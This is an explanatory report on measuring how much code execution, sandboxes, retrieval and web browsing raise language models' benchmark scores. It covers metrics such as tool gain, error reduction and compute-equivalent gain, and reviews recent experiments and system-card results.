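# How much tools and environment access raise the measured performance of language models

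## What does it mean to give a language model tools, and how is the benefit measured?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The answer can draw only on the text in front of the model and on the patterns that training left in its parameters. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which helps with problems that take several steps, but this reasoning draws on the same two sources. Without tools, a model cannot look up a fact that its training missed. It can guess what a program would print but cannot run it, and it can draft an email but cannot send it.

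A tool is a program outside the model that the model can call, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a browser. Most AI systems now sold as agents depend on tools. How much tools add matters in practice because withholding them from a model, for safety or any other reason, means losing that benefit. Measuring this benefit requires comparing the same model with and without tools.

### One tool call, step by step

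The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the ordinary software between a model and its tools. It passes the model its task and runs the programs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, in the developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only writes a structured request, which software elsewhere carries out.

A chemistry question shows the cycle. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, asked models how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a small molecule contains, and offered them a program that counts atoms. The harness first gives the model the question and a description of the tool, including its name and the arguments it takes. The model then generates text as usual, including a call that names the tool and gives the molecule. The harness detects the call, runs the program and appends the output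 to the text. The model continues from this longer text and can make further calls, which the harness handles the same way. The cycle ends when the model gives its answer or reaches a limit set in the harness, which in this experiment was six calls or a fixed number of tokens.

Giving a model tools does not change its parameters. A tool only adds new text to the model's input, and the model has to decide to request that text. Qwen3-8B called an atom-counting tool under four of five wordings of a question and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth wording, the tool would have returned the same number, but the model instead counted atoms in prose until its token budget ran out, and it got the answer wrong.

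This also means a developer can restrict a model without retraining it, by removing a tool from the harness's list or refusing to run certain calls. Training still affects how well a model calls tools. Anthropic publishes standard formats for a few common tools, including a command line, a file editor and a browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

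### Kinds of access

Access means all the tools, files, networks and accounts that a deployed model can use. Four kinds appear often in the research. With code execution, the model writes programs and reads their output, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes don't harm other systems. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a chosen collection of documents and adds them to the model's input. Web browsing lets the model search the open internet, open pages and follow links. Computer use, the broadest of the four, lets the model operate a desktop or an application much as a person would, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes.

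Types of tools overlap. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a sandbox with a command line, a file editor and an internet connection, but no subject-specific tools. One chemistry task asked about the properties of compounds and gave only their names. The model installed Java, downloaded a library that turns chemical names into molecular structures, and ran it. A command line with a network connection is in effect also a retrieval tool and a crude browser, so a tool's label is a poor guide to how much access it gives.

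Two models with identical access to tools can still differ greatly in capability, meaning what they can do with those tools. GPT-5 answered 87.8% of a set of mathematics problems correctly without a sandbox and 97.9% with one, while the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 46.0% to 32.5% on the same problems with the same sandbox.

Some tasks are impossible for a model without tools, however capable it is. Changing a customer's record in a live database, for example, is an action-only task, which the model can't complete by writing text. The no-tools score on such a task is zero by construction, so comparing scores with and without tools measures only whether the model can use the tools. On a mathematics problem or a factual question, a model can score high without tools, so the comparison measures how much tools add to what the model can already do.

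### The basic experiment

To measure the benefit of tools, researchers run a model on the same tasks with and without them, grade both sets of answers in the same way, and compare the scores. Cheng and colleagues did this with seven models from 2025 in six fields, including physics and following detailed instructions. Scores rose in 34 of the 42 combinations of model and field and fell in the other eight.

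Keeping everything else equal is harder. The prompt must change at least enough to tell the model that the tools exist, and often it changes a lot. The sandbox prompt in the same experiment urged models to compute their answers with programs and to explore different approaches freely, so part of any gain may come from that advice. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly for arithmetic problems. Its prompts with and without tools require the same rounding and the same final line. The harness caps every run at 50 calls and 16,000 tokens of output, each condition runs three times, and one automatic grader applies the same numerical tolerance to every answer.

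The token budget needs particular care because spending more tokens can raise a score even without tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without tools on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million and letting the models submit revised answers increased the average score by about 12 percentage points, or by about 8 when the models got no hint whether an answer was right. If the models had also been given a search engine along with the larger budget, readers could have mistakenly attributed those gains to the search engine.

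Developers often let users choose an effort setting, which governs how long a model reasons, but keeping that setting the same doesn't guarantee equal token use. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a harness that prompted a coding agent to stop and report difficulties. The agent used more tokens than its baseline in every comparison, although the model and effort setting were unchanged. The difference need not be large. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), token use with and without tools stayed within about 35% on one family of problems. Reporting token use alongside scores lets readers take any difference into account.

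Even with all this fixed, a tool loop differs from plain answering in several ways at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated these differences by using placebo tools, which kept the descriptions and calls but always returned "no information". On the molecule questions, Qwen3-8B scored 43% when it had to answer at once, 52% when it could reason first, 44% with placebo tools and 92% with real ones. It scored 99% when the researchers put the program's report directly in the prompt. The gain therefore came from the information, and the model lost some of that gain because it did not always call the tools. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline, since 92% is 49 points above the score for immediate answers and 40 above the score for reasoned ones.

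The difference between average scores with and without tools can also hide many changes in individual answers. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. They compared the answers one agent, DeepEyesV2, gave when it called a tool with its answers when tools were switched off. In 9.3% of these cases a wrong answer became right, and in 9.4% a right answer became wrong. The net effect was about zero, although nearly a fifth of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Comparing results problem by problem reveals these changes, along with some other flaws in with-and-without comparisons.

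### Points, errors and odds

The score without tools is p0 and the score with tools is p1, both as fractions between 0 and 1. There are three common measures of the difference.

Tool gain = p1 − p0

Error reduction = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

Odds ratio = [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

Suppose tools raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 55%. The tool gain is 15 percentage points. Errors fall by 25%, from 60 in a hundred to 45. The odds of a correct answer rise from 40:60 (0.67) to 55:45 (1.22), so the odds ratio is about 1.83. Some papers report the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, measured in logits, which here is 0.61. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, uses logits to measure the benefit of longer thinking. Its gains from one effort level to the next range from almost nothing to about 0.4 logits.

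Which of two gains is larger can depend on the measure. The table shows each measure for the toy example and for three of the mathematics results from Cheng and colleagues.

| Case | No tools | With tools | Tool gain | Error reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 40.0% | 55.0% | 15.0 points | 25% | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0% | 41.5% | 15.5 points | 21% | 2.02 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8% | 97.9% | 10.1 points | 83% | 6.48 |
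| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 46.0% | 32.5% | −13.5 points | −25% | 0.57 |

Qwen3-Coder gained one and a half times as many points as GPT-5. GPT-5 gained far more by the other two measures, because the sandbox removed five of every six of its errors. Those measures correct for the ceiling on points, which leaves a model at 88% only 12 points to gain. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared harnesses in 2026 and chose logits for this reason. They argued that the step from 94% to 95% often reflects a bigger improvement in ability than one point in the middle of the scale. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes a measure similar to error reduction that counts "nines of reliability", so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two.

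None of these scales is correct for every purpose. Points suit someone who wants to know how many more tasks get done. The share of errors removed matters more to someone who must find and fix each failure. The odds ratio needs caution when scores are near 0% or 100%, because a few answers can then double it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage-point gains on a mathematics test are hard to compare with those on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023) proposed a common measure. Models get better as developers use more computation, or compute, to train them, so one can express a tool's benefit as the extra training compute that would have improved the model by the same amount.

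1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the tool would have needed to reach the second score.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. They used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. Toolformer, for instance, had about 6.7 billion parameters and could call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least twentyfold. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant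 improvement despite its translator, and the gain was 1. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, had a gain of about 13 on long factual questions. A model that retrieved similar passages while predicting text had a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost no improvement on two others.

The survey also covered enhancements that are not tools, such as better prompts and ways of choosing among many candidate answers. Most produced more than a fivefold gain, and some more than a twentyfold gain, generally for less than 1% of the original training cost.

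The measured gains are large partly because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly with compute, so even a modest improvement corresponds to a large multiple of compute. In one of the surveyed cases, using 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 percentage points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point improvement is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. The tools also supplied abilities that language models of that period lacked, such as reliable arithmetic. The procedure tended to overestimate the gains, because it normally kept the highest ratio found on each benchmark, and the benchmarks came from papers whose authors had an enhancement to promote.

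Davidson and colleagues stress that the individual numbers are rough. Their first estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step, was above 9 on many benchmarks. When they repeated the calculation with a family of models that had probably been trained closer to optimally, most of the results fell between 1.2 and 2. A logarithmic fit for a mathematics model gave a gain of 1.2 million, which is not credible. The measure is also meaningless for tasks that can only be done by taking actions, because no amount of training lets a model without tools complete them. The order of magnitude may be informative for models from 2020 to 2023 on the chosen benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the fivefold figure for policymakers, but it cites the survey and adds no new measurement.

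Later estimates measure related quantities. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute, and used it to estimate how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the first model trained to reason at length. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain at around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, and part of it came from o1 thinking longer when used. Gundlach and colleagues compared harnesses for 18 models and found that a specialised harness could in some cases reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Their baseline harness already had tools, so this figure does not measure what tools add to a bare model. Estimating the current compute-equivalent gain from tool access alone would require new experiments of the kind Davidson and colleagues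 called for, with one family of models in several sizes and tests fixed in advance.

### Forgone value

A benchmark gain describes one model at one time. To ask what a restriction costs as models improve, one needs the gain as a function of capability. Let c stand for a model's capability and V for the value that someone gets from using it. The forgone value is then

F(c) = V(c, full access) − V(c, restricted access).

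V can be a test score, a number of finished tasks or a sum of money. If tools cost something to run, V should be net of that cost. One method, from METR, is to work out what the score is worth at each level of spending, subtract the spending, and keep the best result. F should never be below zero for a user who can ignore an unhelpful tool, but a model that misuses its tools can still produce a negative measured F, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct did in the sandbox.

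If F rises with c, capability and access are complements, meaning each increases the benefit of the other, and a given restriction lowers performance more as models improve. If F falls, they are substitutes, and the restriction lowers performance less as models improve. A model that has memorised more facts needs a search engine less for common questions, which lowers F. On action-only tasks, the value under restriction stays at zero however good the model is, so F rises as the model learns to do the work. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one kind of access to another.

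The answer also depends on the units of V. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied a related gap, between models trained on fast-growing budgets and those trained on fixed ones. They proved that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, but may stay open or widen forever on an unlimited measure. Much the same can happen with tools. Suppose tools take a weak model from 30% to 50% and a strong one from 80% to 95%. F is then 20 points for the weak model and 15 for the strong one, so access looks like a substitute for capability. Now suppose these scores are the success rates on each step of a ten-step job, where the steps are independent and the job is worth nothing unless all ten succeed. The weak model finishes about one job in a thousand with tools and practically none without, while the strong model finishes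 60% with tools and 11% without. F is now almost zero for the weak model and 49 points for the strong one.

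## How much does running code add?

The simplest use of a code interpreter is exact calculation. A model that multiplies two long numbers in text has to predict every digit and can get any of them wrong, while an interpreter computes the product exactly. A program can search through thousands or millions of candidates, far more than a model could write out. Models also use programs to check their answers, for example by substituting a solution back into the original equation. Files let a model store information outside its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Image libraries let it crop, enlarge and measure pictures.

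In a non-mathematical example from Cheng and colleagues, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with exactly the same number of characters and no words in common. This is hard for a language model because it processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. Changing a word to fix the length of one sentence can also introduce a word that another sentence already uses. The model drafted three sentences and wrote a script to count their characters and compare their words. The lengths came out as 90, 95 and 91, and two of the sentences contained "the". After some more attempts, the model switched to using templates to produce many candidate sentences about politics, religion and law, and wrote a second script to test every combination of one sentence from each topic. The script found 363 combinations that met both conditions.

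### Does code make new problems solvable?

A model could in principle do the same search in text, one combination at a time, but Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that the search would not fit in its context window. A loop that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens of Python, however large N is. Writing out the same checks takes a number of tokens proportional to N, and no current context window is long enough for N = 10 million. Similarly, one library call can solve a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns, while the number of steps in a written solution grows with the cube of the number of equations.

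Lin and Xu prove two theorems about this. One concerns the solutions that a model produces with at least some small probability ε. Suppose that solving a problem requires the value of a random function, which assigns a string of m random bits to each input. A model that can call a program for this function gets the string with certainty. A model without the program has to guess, and guesses correctly with probability 2^−m. Let p be the probability that the model produces a full solution with the program, and q the probability that it does so without. Then

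q = p × 2^−m.

For m = 256, the output length of a common cryptographic hash function, q is about 10^77 times smaller than p. If m is large enough, some ε always puts the solution above the threshold with the tool and below it without the tool. However, real hash functions follow published steps and are not random, so a model could in principle carry out those steps in text.

The other theorem covers such cases by adding a limit of B tokens. If writing out an algorithm's steps takes more tokens as the problem grows, the text exceeds any B at some problem size. The program still fits because its length stays about the same.

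Both theorems are close to true by construction, and they show less than they may seem to. The theorem about token limits applies to particular methods, and a different method may give the same answer in fewer tokens. For example, a model without code cannot add up the first ten million whole numbers one by one, but it can apply the formula n(n+1)/2 and answer in a line. Both proofs also assume that a model with tools can do everything it could do without them, since it can choose not to call them. That is true of what a model could do, but in practice a model may call a tool when it would have done better without one.

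Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with a text-only model on competition problems using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If code only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, the text-only model should catch up given enough attempts.

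| Test | Attempts | Text only | With code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH (512 hard problems) | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| Omni-MATH (512 hard problems) | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The text-only model did not catch up with the model that could run code within 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, a contest for strong school students, the remaining gap is only three problems, so the larger Omni-MATH set is better evidence. On that set, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with code and 1.8% only without it. But some of the gap may come from a difference in training. Lin and Xu say they trained the model with code by reinforcement learning, but they label the text-only model in this comparison only as Qwen3-8B. They also limited every answer to 16,384 tokens, which probably hurt the text-only model more.

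Lin and Xu found that running code helped even on problems poorly suited to a standard algorithm. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well a standard algorithm could solve each Omni-MATH problem. Code helped most on the most algorithmic problems, but after 256 attempts it still added about 9 points on the least algorithmic ones.

Their transcripts suggest why. In one problem, the model had to count the pairs (m, n), with m and n up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b fits in a circle of radius a + b. No textbook algorithm does this directly. The model first used geometry to reduce the question to whether an equation has a solution for given m and n. It then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and found 940 that worked. On another problem, the model guessed an answer from a simple case and tested it numerically on a few others before looking for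 a proof.

### Early results with prompting

In program-aided prompting, which appeared in 2022, a model writes its reasoning as a short program, and an interpreter runs the program to get the answer. Few models then had been trained to call tools, so researchers usually put a handful of worked examples in the prompt, a method known as few-shot prompting.

*Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) summarises more than 340 experiments on few-shot tool use that Google ran in 2023 with Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 and GPT-3. The tools included a calculator and a retrieval system, and the tests covered school arithmetic and questions that require combining several facts. In almost all settings, the models did no better with tools than without. Tools did not help even with difficult calculations or rare names, where one would expect them to help most. Some methods cost up to ten times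 as much as using no tools.

The result depended partly on a strong baseline. The Google team let the models without tools imitate the tool by writing the output they expected from it. Jacovi warns against making a model without tools follow a format designed for tool use, since the best way to solve a task without tools may be quite different. Imposing such a format can lower the no-tools score and exaggerate the gain from tools.

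Jacovi thought that training models to use tools was more promising, and the developers of Gemini, GPT-4 and Command-R had already begun to do so. The results for models from 2025, after this change, were very different.

### Seven models with and without a sandbox

Cheng and colleagues' comparison covered six fields, none of which was coding. The mathematics problems came from AIME 2025 and the physics problems from undergraduate courses. The chemistry and biomedical questions were multiple choice, and the biomedical ones tested expert medical knowledge. The other two fields were questions about sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, and writing tasks with constraints that a program can check, like the three sentences above. The table gives the tool gains in percentage points.

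| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi-K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
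| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| Mean without Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +5.1 | +4.3 | −0.4 | +2.0 | +5.3 |

The gains are largest on questions that require computing or checking something. In mathematics, the six stronger models ran numerical computations in 43% of their turns. In biomedicine they gained nothing on average and spent the fewest turns in the sandbox, about 6.5 per question. Running code is little help on a question that tests whether a model knows the right diagnosis.

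GPT-5's loss of 6.8 points in biomedicine is probably more than noise. With 500 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, assuming the two runs are independent. Most of the other biomedical changes are within that range. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models don't make full use of the computer in this field. That could explain why a model gained nothing, but not why it lost points. The prompt, which told models to compute their answers with programs, may have contributed to the loss.

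The sandbox also had internet access, so these gains do not come from code alone. In chemistry, 18% of turns used outside resources, mostly to install specialised software. Cheng and colleagues reworded the test problems so that models could not simply look up the answers, and checked a sample of transcripts by hand. Copied answers therefore probably explain little of the gain, but these checks do not show how much of it came from running programs and how much from being able to download them.

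Stronger models used the computer more, and more purposefully. On average, the six stronger models worked with files in 21% of their turns, ran substantial computations in 12.5% and used outside resources in 6%. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 3%, 3% and 1%, although it took almost twice as many turns (24 against 13). Cheng and colleagues describe it as wandering around the sandbox without getting much done. They counted these activities by matching patterns in the commands, so the percentages are approximate.

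Using the sandbox also changed how much text the models processed. For four models, Cheng and colleagues counted the total tokens in the prompt, the model's own writing and the tools' output. On the long-document questions, the total fell from about 90,000–100,000 tokens per question to 13,000–25,000, because the models searched the files for relevant passages instead of reading everything. This reduction was large enough to lower average token use across all six fields by 16% to 51%.

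That average is misleading for other kinds of task. Across the five fields without long documents, average token use rose by about a fifth for MiniMax-M2 and Kimi-K2, more than doubled for DeepSeek-V3.2, and rose almost sixfold for Qwen3-Coder. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 3,600 tokens per question to 22,000.

Qwen3-Coder had the largest gain in mathematics, 15.5 points, but some of that may come from working longer, which can raise scores even without tools. It used 10,400 tokens per problem with the sandbox and 2,500 without it. Longer work cannot explain the result for Kimi-K2, which gained 4.2 points while its token use fell from 25,700 to 14,900. Running programs seems to have replaced much of its written reasoning.

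Storing documents as files saved tokens but did little for accuracy. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.8% in the sandbox with the documents in files, 1.3 points more than the 60.5% it scored with the documents in its prompt and no sandbox. In the sandbox with the documents in its prompt, it scored 11.9%, probably because the documents used up most of the 131,072 tokens available for the whole run and left little room for tool calls.

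### The cost of calling a tool

Qwen3-4B's losses are harder to explain than its gains, because a model can always answer without using a tool. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, called such losses the "tool-use tax". They used GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic word problems, and added irrelevant or confusing sentences to many of the problems. The only tool was a calculator. They started with plain step-by-step reasoning and changed one thing at a time.

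| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Prompt in tool-calling format, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool calls that return nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The difference between neighbouring rows gives the effect of each step, and the three effects add up to the total:

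tool gain = effect of format + effect of calling protocol + effect of execution.

For GPT-4.1-mini this is −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points. The calculator's output helped, but by less than the model lost from working through tool calls. Qwen3-4B lost 54.2 points to the protocol and regained 21.4 from the calculator. The format alone barely lowered Qwen3-4B's score, but it lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's by 12.8 points.

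The protocol figures probably overstate how much making calls hurts performance. A model that calls the calculator and gets an empty reply may do worse than one that never called it, and this experiment counts that harm as part of the protocol. Restoring the real calculator removes the harm, which the experiment then counts as a benefit of execution. The split between protocol and execution therefore depends on how badly each model reacts to an empty reply, but the total effect does not, and all three models did worse with a working calculator than without one.

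All three models lost more accuracy with the calculator on the unaltered problems than on average across all versions, altered and unaltered. On the unaltered problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with plain reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, a loss of 17.8 points. Its average loss across all versions was 14.1 points. Distracting text therefore did not cause the loss, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a weakness that appears when a problem contains such text.

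A more convincing explanation is that the models rarely needed the calculator. Zhang and colleagues looked at the problems that a model solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one. The model had already solved 90% to 95% of them by plain reasoning. Yet every problem carried the risk of a badly handled call, and with the working calculator, 50% to 70% of the wrong answers came from runs with too few successful calculations to finish the problem.

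The loss was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.5 points, on questions that require finding facts in several passages. The tools for those questions included searching and reading individual sentences.

Easy test questions also make gains from tools hard to measure. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *TIDE-Bench* that Qwen3-4B answered 81% of GSM8K correctly without tools, which leaves little room for a gain. They therefore kept only the 500 problems that were hardest for the model without tools. They report that the benefit of tools depends strongly on the task.

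Stopping a model from finishing too early recovers some of the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier that runs when the model is about to answer and can require another tool call. Combined with an extra reflection step after each calculation, this raised Qwen3-4B from 50.6% to 74.9% on held-out problems, recovering about three quarters of the loss relative to plain reasoning. The same combination recovered less than a quarter of the loss for Qwen3-32B and only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

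These results come from small or older models with a very limited tool, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. They do show that a measured gain depends on both how useful the tool is and how skilled the model is at using it, and training can improve that skill.

### What training with tools changes

Cheng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B in their sandbox. The training questions covered general material such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news, and did not overlap with the test questions. They put the source material in files, often among unrelated ones, so the model had to explore the sandbox to answer.

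After this training, the model's mathematics score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% in the sandbox and from 46.0% to 51.0% without it. The tool gain therefore went from −13.5 points to +2.3, and it became positive in all six fields. The average number of turns fell from 24 to 7, and the model did something useful with the computer in a larger share of them.

A control experiment indicates that the gains came from practice with the tools. Cheng and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same material in text only, and its mathematics score in the sandbox rose only from 32.5% to 33.1%. The same sandbox training helped Qwen3-Coder less, which already used a computer well. It gained 1.2 points in mathematics with the sandbox and 12.2 on long documents, and lost 2.3 on following instructions.

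More tool use does not always improve accuracy. Lin and Xu also trained their model to call the interpreter earlier. Adding a bonus to the reward for early calls made training collapse, so they instead adjusted the advantage, a number computed from the reward that sets how strongly training reinforces each answer. The average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

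### Charts, shapes, documents and mathematics

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) compares the results of much stronger models with and without tools on several tests, always at the highest effort setting. In the three tests that use images or documents, the models with tools had an image-cropping tool and a sandbox containing the image or document and standard software libraries.

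| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading charts) | 42.6% → 86.2% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% |
| BenchCAD (reconstructing 3D parts) | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 85.4% → 85.1% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% |

Chartography, from the company Surge AI, has 100 tasks with specialised charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. Experts set a range of acceptable answers for each chart. Tools doubled Fable 5.1's score and removed about three quarters of the errors of all three models.

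Most of this gain probably comes from measuring charts more precisely. A model that only looks at the picture has to estimate where a curve lies between two gridlines. With code, it can find the curve's exact position in the image and convert that into a value. If the label 0 on an axis is at pixel row 400, the label 100 is at row 100, and the point being read is at row 190, the value is 100 × (400 − 190) / (400 − 100) = 70. A model that understood the chart perfectly might still estimate 65 by eye, and would get no credit if the accepted range is narrow. Anthropic also found that analysing and cropping images with code can be much cheaper than having a model reason for longer.

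In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of an industrial part from several angles and must write a program that builds the part in 3D. The grader splits space into small cubes, counts the cubes that both the correct part and the model's version fill, and divides by the number that at least one of them fills. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Anthropic used a random sample of 1,000 of the full test's 17,900 parts.

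Without tools, the model has to submit a program it has never run, whereas with them it can run the program, compare the resulting shape with the pictures and correct the differences. Anthropic links the gain to checking intermediate results in this way. This also helps in ordinary programming, where a model can run its code before handing it over.

GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, contains 100 requests based on documents from fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Typical tasks include reading a dosage table that runs over several pages and finding a clause in a nested exhibit. Another model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and the score is the share of criteria the answer meets. With tools, Fable 5 gained 4.4 points, Opus 5 gained 2.1, and Fable 5.1 lost 0.3, which is effectively no change.

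About 15% of the criteria were still unmet without tools, so the models' high scores do not fully explain why the gains were small. Most of the work is finding, understanding and combining the relevant passages, which a model can do by reading and a program can do little to help with. Code would help with long calculations or fine visual detail, but few of the remaining failures seem to have involved either. The scoring also differs from Chartography's. A slightly wrong figure may fail only one criterion out of many on this test, whereas it fails a chart question completely.

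Older results for images are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports scores on questions about figures from biology papers of 54.9% without an image-cropping tool and 69.2% with one. But Anthropic also switched on extended reasoning for the higher score, so it is unclear how much of the 14.3-point gain came from cropping. The agent that Guo and colleagues studied could also crop and enlarge images, but its gains and losses from doing so cancelled out, so access to image tools does not guarantee a gain like the one on Chartography.

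For mathematics, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, on ArXivMath. This is a set of 49 problems that the MathArena project drew from the abstracts of research papers posted in June 2026. Each problem has a single final answer that a grader can check. The model scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. With four runs per problem, those scores correspond to 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196, and a difference of five could easily be chance.

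The model may also have seen some of the June abstracts in training, which would raise both scores and leave less for tools to add. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.8% on AIME 2025 without tools and 100% with Python, so tools had similarly little room to raise its score. Anthropic suspected contamination there too. When a model already solves more than 90% of the problems, neither test can show how much running code would help with harder mathematics.

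## How much do retrieval and web browsing add?

Unlike a code interpreter, which lets a model calculate, retrieval and browsing can supply facts that the model never learned. Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is the simpler of the two.

### One search or many

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used one of the simplest forms of RAG to answer questions such as who directed a particular film. It has four steps:

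1. The software uses the question as a search query.
2. A retrieval program compares the query with an index of passages, in this case paragraphs from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and ranks them by relevance. Mallen and colleagues tried BM25, which looks for passages that share distinctive words with the query, and Contriever, a neural network that can also match passages with a similar meaning in different words.
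3. The software adds the top-ranked paragraph to the prompt.
4. The model reads the question and the paragraph together and writes an answer.

The model does not control this search, so it cannot look for another paragraph if the top one describes a different film with the same title.

A model that browses chooses each step itself and can use what it has already read to do so. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave models three tools. One returns ten search results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. Another opens a page, and the third finds text within it. The model could search up to five times and open up to five pages. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a more persistent system that changes direction in response to what it finds. It can also run Python, so scores for browsing agents sometimes include a benefit from code.

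Search can supply facts too obscure for the model to have memorised or too recent for its training data. It can also help the model work through a long chain of clues and give the user sources to check. How much search improves performance depends heavily on which of these a question requires.

### Rare facts

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about 16 kinds of relationship, such as a person's occupation or place of birth. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each subject was. Adding one paragraph found by the retrieval system Contriever raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from about 34% to 41%.

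Most of the benefit came on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular ones, GPT-3 answered 19% of questions correctly without retrieval and a much smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered 16%, so making models larger had barely helped. A model with 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on these questions once it had a retrieved paragraph. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval, because it had memorised the answers and the paragraph could mislead it.

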